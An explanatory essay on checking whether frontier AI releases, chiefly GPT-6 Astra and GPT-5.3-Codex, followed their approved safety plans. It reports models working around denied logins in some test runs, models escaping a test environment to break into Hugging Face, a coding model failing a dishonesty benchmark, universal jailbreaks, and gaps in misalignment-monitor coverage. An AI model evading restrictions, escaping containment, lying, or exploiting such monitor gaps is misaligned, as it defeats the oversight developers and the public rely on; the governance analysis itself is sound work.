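# Verifying that AI releases made under time pressure follow their approved plans

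## What an approved release plan contains and who approves it

A release plan for an AI model is an approved statement of which version the developer will release, to whom, in what stages, with which safeguards and after which tests. These plans matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, because some of them can now break into well-protected computer systems. One body approves the plan and other people carry it out, often within days and across several products at once, so the public release can differ from the approved one even if nobody intends it.

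### The stages of a release

While training a frontier model, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular points in training, and chooses some of them for further work. These training runs are large; OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialised chips to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship release of September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

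Employees usually get a new model before customers do, and this internal use already carries risk if the model can act on its own. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra first had to pass a set of "blocking" alignment evaluations, which test whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions. A period of restricted use followed before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent. A blocking evaluation is a gate, a condition that a release must meet before it can move to its next stage.

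Outside testers start at about the same time. For Astra, they included SecureBio (a nonprofit that studies biological risks), Irregular (a security company) and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body). They did not all test the same version. SecureBio alone received a pre-release checkpoint, a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals on biology, and two configurations with safeguards switched on. All of these were called Astra, but each may have differed from what customers later received.

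The last stages widen access. In a staged release, this happens in steps, with a decision before each one. According to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI opened the model to selected organizations on 3 September and promised it "in the coming days" to paying ChatGPT users and to developers using its programming interface (the API).

At every stage the developer relies on safeguards, which are measures that limit harm from a model. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others are separate from it, such as rules about who may have an account, or classifiers, which are smaller programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. The developer usually describes the tests, their results and the safeguards in a system card, a document it publishes alongside the model. The system card is the closest thing to a release plan that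 most outsiders will read.

### Safety frameworks and the people who approve

Most large AI developers have a safety framework, a published policy that ties measured capabilities to required safeguards and release decisions. The framework sets the general rules, and each release plan applies them to one model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described safeguards for deployment. Nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and nine addressed when or how often the developer would run its tests, which can be during training, before release and after it.

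OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level, which could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Who approves a release plan depends on the company and the country. For Astra, OpenAI staff wrote an internal Safeguards Report, the Safety Advisory Group used it to make a recommendation, and the company's leadership, which could approve or stop the whole release, decided that the safeguards were sufficient for public launch. A committee of the board can also be given power to delay a launch against management's wishes, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was in 2024. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose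 approval either company needed before deploying a model above an agreed level of capability. A government agency can forbid a release only where a law or a signed agreement gives it that power. Otherwise, it can test the model and report what it finds, as the UK institute did with Astra.

### The conditions for GPT-6 Astra as a list of clauses

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 1 September it published *Path to Astra* (2026), which confirmed the Critical level and explained how OpenAI planned to release the model anyway. OpenAI wrote that the safeguards had to cover both the risk that malicious users would use Astra to attack hardened systems and the risk that Astra itself would take harmful actions that nobody had authorized.

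*Path to Astra* is a public blog post, and parts of it are more reassuring than specific, but most of it can be rewritten as checkable clauses. Three terms need explaining first. A zero-day is a software flaw that its makers do not yet know about. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's refusals. Daybreak is OpenAI's program for vetted cybersecurity defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company split the program into two tiers, Blue and Red, in August. Blue is meant for everyday defensive work and Red for more aggressive work such as penetration testing.

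1. OpenAI assigns Astra the Critical level because the model meets at least one of two tests. Either it can, without human help, find zero-days in many well-protected critical systems that are in real use and build working exploits "of all severity levels" for them, or it can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. *Partly checkable from outside: the designation is public, most of the evidence is not.*
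2. While developing Astra, OpenAI isolates its training infrastructure, controls network access and monitors the work. *OpenAI only.*
3. Astra refuses disallowed cyber requests, and classifiers and later detection stand behind the refusals. *Partly checkable from outside: any customer can send requests, but cannot see which layer stopped them.*
4. Accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk get a stricter version of the refusals and closer monitoring. *OpenAI only.*
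5. OpenAI retests the jailbreaks found in earlier testing and runs a new round of attacks on the safeguards. *OpenAI only, apart from the testers it hires, who know their own share.*
6. Astra meets a "very high standard" of alignment, above all in respecting restrictions and staying within its authorized scope. *OpenAI only.*
7. In public use, a monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorized behavior and automatically stops it. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be asked to review the action; through the API the task stops. *Partly checkable from outside: users see the stops, not the misses or the coverage.*
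8. Only a small group of "alpha testers" can use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first. *Partly checkable from outside: other customers can confirm that they lack the access, but not who has it.*
9. Access through Daybreak Blue expands afterwards, to support defensive use. *Checkable from outside.*
10. OpenAI publishes a system card at launch with more detail on its safety, security and alignment testing. *Checkable from outside.*

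An outsider can verify two of the ten clauses, and these are among the least important for safety. The release depends most on the clauses about how the model behaves and how closely OpenAI monitors it, and verifying those depends wholly or partly on OpenAI. The plan also lacks a launch date. OpenAI declined to give one at its briefing on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, and launched two days later.

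### What OpenAI did

The system card came out on launch day, as clause 10 requires. It also supplies most of the public evidence on the other clauses.

OpenAI reported that Astra, working without expert guidance, broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. Experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the real product's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official version. In one of Irregular's test suites, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because the tests were different. If OpenAI's capability finding was wrong, it was probably too cautious, since the Critical level brings stricter duties.

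The refusals are easier to test. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can't rerun that test without the prompts, but a customer can try similar requests. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version at launch blocked exploit creation and was limited to defensive tasks such as secure code review. OpenAI reports that Astra with ordinary safeguards completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit. If independent researchers found that ordinary accounts could complete half of such tasks, they would have good reason to suspect that the deployed configuration was not the one tested.

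For clause 5, OpenAI reported no material weakening against old jailbreaks. Its automated searches found new ones that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added countermeasures, which it was still testing when it published the card. Four private firms hired to attack the safeguards found no jailbreak that met the severity criteria. The clause requires only that the testing take place, so by this account OpenAI met it. Whether the launch should have waited until the countermeasures were fully tested is a question about the quality of the plan.

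Clause 6 is harder to judge because OpenAI attached no number to it. In one test, the company planted tempting but forbidden targets near very difficult hacking problems, and Astra attacked none of them. In another, Astra met warnings such as a denied login while doing office work, and it looked for a way around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The second test mostly covers low-stakes situations, and OpenAI ran it without the surrounding safeguards, many of which would plausibly have stopped the model. A reader can't tell whether 19% meets a "very high standard", and an auditor with full access may not be able to either, because almost any result can satisfy a clause that has no threshold.

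The clearest gap concerns monitoring. In its launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI stated that it had added the misalignment monitor to "all tool-using inference" in the external release, meaning every case in which Astra uses tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI listed exceptions deep in the system card. It said it does not apply the monitor to Chat Completions, one of its programming interfaces, because Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. On a second interface, the Responses API, some requests have no lasting identifier linking them into one conversation. The monitor still examines these requests and can alert the customer, but it cannot pause the work automatically.

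Two days earlier, OpenAI had written without qualification that a task flagged through the API would stop, but for those requests it does not. The approved plan may have contained the exception, and the blog post left it out. Engineers may have discovered the limit late, and leadership accepted it. Or perhaps nobody made a decision. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, and only the last would depart from the plan.

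Access took a less direct path than clauses 8 and 9 suggest. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the alpha testers include the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access program, but OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI planned to expand access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", which only OpenAI can judge. By 21 November, eleven weeks after launch, it had not extended this access to Blue customers. On its help page for Daybreak, OpenAI said that only Red customers could use Astra with reduced refusals, that Blue customers still had the standard safeguards, and that it was "working on extending" the reduced refusals to Blue.

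OpenAI never promised a date for Blue, so it has not broken clause 9. But *Path to Astra* does not mention Red. If the alpha testers were all Red customers, OpenAI kept to the announced order of access, and the help page just uses another name for the first group. If Red is a wider group, OpenAI added a stage between the two it had announced. That may well have been a sensible and properly approved decision, since Red customers go through stronger verification. The public record does not show whether Red is a wider group or, if it is, whether the added stage was approved.

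The list was also out of date within 26 days of the launch. On 29 September, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, can hand work to other agents, and works within a time budget, a setting that Astra's other products did not have. OpenAI tested dots separately and added the results to the system card. None of the ten clauses settles whether the 3 September approval of Astra also covered a product like this.

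Everything above is based on OpenAI's public account. The company withholds some details of the Safeguards Report that informed the approval, some of them because attackers could use them, so the real plan may be stricter or looser than the ten clauses. Even insiders would have difficulty knowing whether the company had carried out the plan, because OpenAI's leaders approved the safeguards and other people then had to configure the model, the classifiers and the access rules in each product.

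## What it means for a release to match its plan

A release conforms to its plan if it satisfies every clause. An examiner checks each clause separately and marks it met if the evidence shows that the developer did what it required, not met if the evidence shows that the developer didn't, and undeterminable if the evidence leaves the matter open. If any clause is not met, the release departed from its plan. If no clause has failed but some are undeterminable, the examiner cannot say whether the release conformed. A percentage score would obscure departures, because a release can meet nine clauses out of ten and still fail the most important one.

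By this standard, the public cannot tell whether the GPT-6 Astra release followed its plan. An auditor with access to OpenAI's evidence could determine whether the release met most of the unresolved clauses, but not the promise of a "very high standard" of alignment, because that promise has no threshold.

Many clauses require the developer to apply a certain safeguard if the model has a certain capability. A developer can meet such a clause by applying the safeguard or by being right that the model lacks the capability. The second option causes a lot of trouble in practice because the developer usually decides for itself whether the model has the capability.

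### The parts of conformance

The released checkpoint has to be the approved one, and a product name is not enough to establish that. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts two checkpoints as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Further training can change a model's behavior a great deal without making it a new model by this definition. A plan therefore needs to identify the exact checkpoint, for example by a fingerprint computed from its weights.

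Users receive a served configuration, which is the weights together with the system prompt, classifiers, routing, tools and access rules. The same weights can behave very differently in two configurations. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and intentionally routed some high-risk cybersecurity traffic to a less capable model, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In the cloud version of Codex, the model had no network access by default, but users could turn access on for each project. A plan that describes only the default settings leaves out configurations that many people will use.

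New products raise the same issue. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a new review if a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model makes the existing safety reports "no longer reasonably applicable". The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. If that rule still applied in September, deciding whether Astra's approval covered dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched four weeks later, means judging whether Astra's safety reports still held for agents of that kind.

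A release matches its plan only if the right people have access, and who has access often determines which tests the developer has to run. Google may skip its full capability assessment when it gives a model to a small number of trusted testers, provided that "the appropriate governance function" accepts the risk. If Google then opened the same model to the public without the assessment, it would depart from its framework. The intended access is also easy to misread. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program for GPT-5.3-Codex, any logged-in user had the advanced cyber capabilities by default, and only people who used them frequently had to verify their identity. The program's name suggests that only vetted users could reach those capabilities.

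The release must also pass its gates in the right order. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, then reviews the safeguards, and then leadership decides. A model that passes a required test a week after launch has missed the gate, because the gate was there to stop the launch if the test went badly. The framework also lets leadership decide without the advisory group, so a launch without the group's recommendation would not necessarily depart from the plan.

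Tests should cover the version that shipped. For GPT-5.3-Codex, hired attackers spent 3,526 hours trying to get past the Safety Reasoner, a model that blocks dangerous cyber requests and answers. During these tests, the Safety Reasoner was protecting earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2-Thinking in December and ending with GPT-5.2-Codex in January. OpenAI also changed the Safety Reasoner's configuration a few times during this period. It acknowledged that the newer model could change some results, "but likely not significantly". Irregular and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, received a "near-final, representative version". A plan can allow tests on a version similar to the final model, so these tests did not necessarily depart from the plan. But the plan then has to define how similar the version must be, and someone has to check what changed after the tests. If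 the plan requires tests on "the model" without defining this, a strict examiner would not count these tests.

Finally, the promised monitoring has to be running, with the promised coverage and the ability to do what the plan assumes. OpenAI monitored all internal use of Codex through its standard software, but asynchronously, reviewing actions after they had happened. This satisfies a clause that requires monitoring, but not one that requires a monitor capable of stopping harmful actions.

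### Adequacy, drift and amendment

Conformance is separate from adequacy, which is whether the plan would keep the risk acceptably low if everyone followed it. The GPT-5.3-Codex release illustrates the difference. On a deliberately hard test set, the Safety Reasoner caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have. The hired attackers found six universal jailbreaks, each of which worked on all six sample requests they were given. OpenAI judged that these were "not blocking" and said it would fix them. The UK AI Security Institute developed another universal jailbreak in about ten hours. If the plan only required OpenAI to run these tests and show the results to the Safety Advisory Group, the release conformed. In that case, someone who thinks a company should not launch with six known universal jailbreaks is objecting to the plan's adequacy.

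The same objection can apply to a whole safety framework. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analyzed which actions OpenAI's framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and concluded that it guarantees no mitigation practices. This distinction is useful for examiners because a developer can break only demands, so a framework is easier to conform to when it encourages more and demands less.

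A departure can also make a release safer. If engineers add a classifier on launch day without asking anyone, the served configuration is no longer the approved one, even if the risk went down. An examiner should still record this as a departure, because the next unapproved change may increase the risk.

Execution drift is a departure from the plan that nobody with authority decided on. An open amendment is a change to the plan that the approver makes on the record before it takes effect. OpenAI's framework has a fairly strict procedure for one kind of amendment. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than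 the other developer's.

A developer may leave the text of a clause alone but announce, at or after launch, what the clause was always supposed to mean. This falls between drift and a rule change, because somebody made a decision but the rule stayed the same. An examiner then has to decide whether the developer's reading is right.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks how AI companies keep their safety commitments. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sets out the group's complaints against OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. The group alleges that OpenAI, Google and xAI each approved a release that broke the company's own safety framework. Its complaint against Anthropic is about changes to the framework itself. Nobody in these disputes claims that staff released something their leaders had not approved.

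### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "ambiguous" clause

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, its first launch at that level, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The Preparedness Framework's requirements for this level include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to stop a model that acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put them in place.

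In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It wrote that it had meant to require these safeguards only where a model has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction. In the framework's table, the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column describing the risk, which is that a skilled hacking model that can also work alone for a long time might get past OpenAI's own controls. The next column, which states the requirement, doesn't include that condition.

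OpenAI's reading has some merit. Under the framework, staff should identify how harm could occur and then choose safeguards against it, and a model that cannot work alone for long is unlikely to cause this particular harm. Appendix C.2 also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one way to meet the misalignment standard. However, a developer that takes this route needs test results showing that the model can't act autonomously in the way the threat model describes. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that these proxies, together with the judgment of internal experts, had shown no such autonomy.

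The main question is what OpenAI should assume when it doesn't know whether a model is dangerous. It assumed that the model's cyber capability was dangerous because it couldn't rule that out, but that its autonomy was not because it had no good evidence of danger. This difference may be because the framework treats long-range autonomy as a "research category", an area that OpenAI does not yet measure rigorously, but that does not make the assumption about autonomy any safer. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, given that the model's less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

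Other readers mostly agree with the Midas Project's reading of the text. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from before the dispute, also said that High cyber capability triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, though its summary added "probably". Either side could cite a second clause in the framework. It requires a "misalignment" safeguards report for any model with High capabilities in any tracked category, but it appears in the row for long-range autonomy, under the heading "Potential response".

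The documents also show that the accusation is wrong in one respect, because the clause covers only large-scale internal deployment. Gallagher writes that the High classification should have triggered the safeguards, and the press coverage framed the complaint as one about the public release. OpenAI could have released the model publicly without misalignment safeguards and still met this clause, as long as its own staff were not using the model at scale. They probably were, since OpenAI described a "large-scale monitoring system" for internal Codex use, but the framework does not define "large-scale".

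On the plain reading, the clause was almost certainly not met. OpenAI conceded that its asynchronous monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment, and it lacked the test results that Appendix C.2 asks for. On OpenAI's reading, whether the clause was met can't be determined, because there was no robust test of the condition. An outsider can't mark it as met on either reading. The plain reading is stronger, because the requirement is already limited to large-scale internal deployment, and a second limit could have been added in the same line if one was wanted.

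OpenAI may have carried out its release plan for GPT-5.3-Codex perfectly, even if it broke its framework by approving that plan. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the safeguards and found them sufficient, and there is no sign that staff then released something else.

The same clause came up again in July, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to satisfy even OpenAI's version of the condition. The founder of the Midas Project asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the incident thoroughly and would publish a technical report. The incident involved later models, so it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February,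 but OpenAI's February reading of the clause would no longer excuse the company.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the identity of a model

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models spend more computation on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), then in force, required a risk assessment for the first external release of a new model, and another for later versions with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

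The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, presumably those in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025). When the Midas Project followed up, Google added that it had also run "additional safety evaluations", which had shown the launch to be safe. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher concludes that the updated Deep Think was probably running on an entirely new model, which users had for seven days before Google announced it.

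Google's own documents support parts of both accounts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as "an optional setting" of Gemini 3 Pro, which fits the spokesperson's first answer. But when Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro, it said that the model's "upgraded core intelligence" had debuted the week before in Deep Think, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Google DeepMind's current product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, also lists the 84.6% score under that newer name. The first answer seems to have been wrong, or at least to have left out the important part.

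In November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro but held back the first Gemini 3 Deep Think for further safety testing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. If Deep Think needed its own tests then, it is hard to see why a much stronger version could rely on the ordinary model's tests.

Whether this was a new model matters less than both sides suggest, because Google also had to assess a later version of Gemini 3 Pro if the performance gain was material. The benchmark comparison exaggerates the gain by setting a mode that thinks for longer against one that doesn't. A comparison with the previous Deep Think would be fairer. Still, a 53-point jump is difficult to dismiss without checking.

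Google may well have checked. Its "additional safety evaluations" could amount to the assessment that the framework required, and the framework lets it skip steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate". The reassessment clause does not require Google to publish anything, so the missing publication that the Midas Project asked about does not breach it. Whether Google met the clause cannot be determined without more records. An auditor could settle it with two: the identifier of the checkpoint behind Deep Think on 12 February, and the dated results of the additional evaluations.

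Google changed the rule two months later. In the 2025 version, Google explained that it reassesses models with material gains because such gains may undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The April 2026 version turns this explanation into a second condition, so Google now does a further assessment only if the model has improved materially and Google also believes the improvement could undermine those reasons. This narrows the commitment, and an outsider can no longer use a benchmark score alone to argue that an assessment is required. Google made the amendment openly by publishing the new text, but the version history describes the change only as "more detail on our risk management process", so a reader would have to compare the two documents to notice it.

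### xAI and the scope of a threshold

xAI's case involves a clause with a number in it. The account comes from Gallagher, writing for the accuser, and the details are unconfirmed. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for dishonesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply, because the model was designed for coding.

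If Gallagher describes the clause accurately, xAI did not meet it. The clause stated the test, the limit and the consequence, and the result was well over the limit. A developer can exempt coding models, but it must write the exemption into the clause before the release. Gallagher adds that coding models may deserve stricter limits, because they often act on their own and so pose a greater risk of loss of control. That is a reasonable argument about whether the clause was adequate, but it doesn't affect whether xAI followed it.

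xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, and here Gallagher's account seems to contain a slip. It gives the model "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". A model that is honest 49% of the time would be dishonest 51% of the time and would fail, so Gallagher presumably means a dishonesty rate of 49%.

A score close to a 50% limit may pass or fail by chance. On a test with 1,000 independent questions, a result near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a model that scored 49% on one run could easily score 51% on the next. A developer that can run the test several times, or with several system prompts, can choose the result it prefers. The clause therefore needs to fix the number of runs and the configuration as well as the limit, and it should state whether the average or the whole margin of error must fall within the limit. A 50% limit is also weak, since a model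 that lies in 49% of cases would conform to it.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to apply certain safeguards or pause if a model reached certain capabilities. According to Gallagher, whose account of Anthropic's documents is likewise unconfirmed, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect. It was thinner and attached no binding mitigations to its risk tiers, but it was the document that counted under the law. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause.

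Anthropic defended the change openly. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that policy had created pressure to judge models less capable.

Dropping a commitment is not a failure to conform, because releases before version 3.0 have to meet the old policy and later ones have to meet the new one. Anthropic would have departed from its policy if it had shipped a model that the old version required it to hold back and then changed the policy afterwards, but Gallagher does not claim this. Gallagher's complaint is that the new commitments are too weak, which an examiner who only checks conformance would never raise. Weakening a framework makes it easier to conform to, so a company's conformance record can improve while its safeguards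 get worse.

The second document creates a separate problem, because an examiner has to know which one to use. OpenAI now also has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under the California law, and the Preparedness Framework continues alongside it. The two overlap but have different requirements. The second cyber tier in the governance framework closely follows the wording of the High level in the Preparedness Framework, but it doesn't require misalignment safeguards. OpenAI promises only "appropriate" mitigations that reduce the risk to acceptable levels. The Midas Project could not have made its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex under the governance framework, because that framework doesn't contain the disputed clause.

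Google has kept a single framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, tentatively welcomes this and calls Anthropic's and OpenAI's use of separate documents unnecessary. One possible advantage of separate documents is that a company may promise more in a voluntary one if it does not risk a fine for every clause, though those stronger promises are also the easiest to drop.

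The deadline for publishing amendments also matters. OpenAI commits to publishing material changes to its governance framework within 30 days of making them. Astra launched 27 days after OpenAI first announced that the model might be at the Critical level. If a company with a 30-day rule changed a requirement at the start of a period that short, it could release the model under the new requirement and publish the change after the launch without breaking the rule.

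### What a plan has to specify

In each of these disputes, the two sides mostly agreed on what the company had done but disagreed about what it had promised. A more precise plan could have settled much of that disagreement in advance. The table compares the vague or disputed wording with invented examples of wording that an examiner could check.

| A plan must specify | Vague or disputed wording | Wording that an examiner could check |
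|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | "Gemini 3 Deep Think" | The checkpoint with this fingerprint, system prompt 14 and classifier version 6 |
| Scope | A limit on dishonesty, with coding models in dispute | Every model offered to customers, including coding models |
| Measurable threshold | "a material increase in performance" | A rise of 10 points on any of five named benchmarks since the last assessed checkpoint |
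| Named approver | "the appropriate governance function" | The chief safety officer, or one named deputy, signs before each stage |
| Amendment rule | Publication within 30 days of a change | A change applies to a release only after the approver has signed it and the company has published it |

The identifier comes first because every other clause refers to "the model", and a test result means little if nobody knows which checkpoint produced it. The approver is the element companies most often leave out of what they publish. The GovAI review criticizes Google's framework for not specifying who makes which decisions or who can block a deployment. Without a named approver, nobody can distinguish an amendment from drift, since the difference is whether the right person made the decision.

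Thresholds are the hardest part to write. One of the two tests for OpenAI's Critical level depends on loose phrases such as "of all severity levels" and "many". After the Hugging Face attack, even the founder of the Midas Project, who thought the models had reached this level, conceded that the wording was open to dispute. Precise numbers have other problems. Developers can aim just under them, and a benchmark that separates dangerous models from safe ones this year may be useless next year. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and forbidding judgment would be strange when the tests are this immature.

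A plan can leave room for judgment and still be checkable if it requires the judgment to be recorded. A plan that promises a "very high standard" of alignment could instead require a named person to review the results of listed tests on the final checkpoint and sign a written decision, with reasons, before launch. The examiner can then check whether the review took place, when, and on which checkpoint. The reviewer may still have judged badly, but others can dispute the written reasons.

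## How releases come to depart from their plans

Even a precisely worded plan can go wrong when people carry it out. When a launch is close, testers may have too few days or may test an earlier checkpoint than the one being released. Someone may report an approval that nobody gave, a partner company may go ahead on its own, or the required documents may come out late. The best-known cases date from 2022 to 2025, and the companies involved have since changed some of their procedures.

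The evidence for these cases varies in quality. It comes from unnamed sources, internal documents that few people have seen, and testimony under oath. Two events in 2026 added much to what was known about OpenAI. In early April, the *New Yorker* published an investigation of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes the documents behind it, including memos by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both later left to found AI companies. Later that month, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI executives and directors to attack Altman's credibility. Sworn witnesses, unlike unnamed sources, risk prosecution for lying,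 but they can still misremember events or repeat secondhand accounts.

### Tests get only the days that are left

Many safety tests come last because testers need a nearly finished model. If leadership has fixed the launch date and training runs late, less time is left for testing. Testers may then make fewer attempts at each task, give hired attackers fewer hours, or run tests at the same time when the results of one should have shaped the next. They may also have no time for a second round to check whether fixes worked. Every planned test may still take place, so comparing the release with a plan that only lists the tests would not reveal that testing was cut back.

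The standard example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Two months later, the *Washington Post* reported that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush a new protocol for testing catastrophic risks to meet the launch date leadership had set. The tests took about a week, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before they began. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* relays the account of three unnamed sources, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* puts the testing time at under a week, but it relies on the same *Washington Post* article, so it is not independent confirmation.

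OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she admitted that the launch had been stressful. An unnamed member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which runs the tests for catastrophic risks, said the team had completed all the tests, but on a compressed schedule, and that OpenAI was rethinking its whole approach. If that is right, the critics and the company may both have described the events accurately. The release would have followed a plan that only required the tests to be completed, but not one that also set a minimum amount of testing.

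The launch party is weaker evidence than it seems, since companies book such events early and can cancel them. The more important question is whether a bad result could still have stopped the launch. OpenAI delayed GPT-4o's voice feature until the autumn for further safety tests, which is some evidence that a bad result could have stopped part of the launch. The Decoder treats this delay as another sign of haste, but it also shows that OpenAI could hold back a feature it had already announced.

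A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety when testers have had less time. Suppose that a team finds serious flaws in a model at random, at a constant average rate of one every two weeks. The chance of finding nothing in *t* weeks is then e^(−t/2), which is 61% after one week and about 2% after eight. A clean result after one week would therefore be weak evidence that the model is safe, even if the testers ran every test on the list. These numbers are invented, and a company can make up for some of the lost time with more testers or better automation. But to prevent testing from being cut back in this way, a plan has to specify the amount of work, such as the hours spent attacking the model or the attempts per task, as well as the names of the tests.

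In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This shows that OpenAI can give up a release, but one case doesn't establish that the tests now get enough time. Earlier the same month, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra while it was still testing countermeasures against newly found jailbreaks.

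### The tests cover an earlier checkpoint

A developer can save weeks by testing a model while still training it. It sends the testers a checkpoint, continues training, and then releases a later checkpoint, so the test results are for a model that never reached the public. This can happen without anyone deciding to skip a test, and it may be nobody's job to compare the tested version with the released one.

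In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, down from months. The article also raised the concern that OpenAI often ran its safety tests on earlier checkpoints instead of the released models, which a former OpenAI technical staff member called bad practice. Most of the newspaper's sources were unnamed. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were basically identical to the released models and that automation had made its testing faster.

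OpenAI may well have been right that the differences were small, but a company can check this instead of assuming it. Automated tests are easy to repeat. If the earlier checkpoint refused 97% of 1,000 dangerous requests and the final one refuses 94%, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 requests, it easily could be. Human attacks are harder to repeat, because skilled attackers need days or weeks and may find a different weakness each time. A developer in a hurry can therefore rerun the automated tests on the final checkpoint, but usually has to argue that the old results from human attacks still apply.

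OpenAI has since become more open about this, although the practice continues. For instance, it disclosed in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that some tests had not covered the final version.

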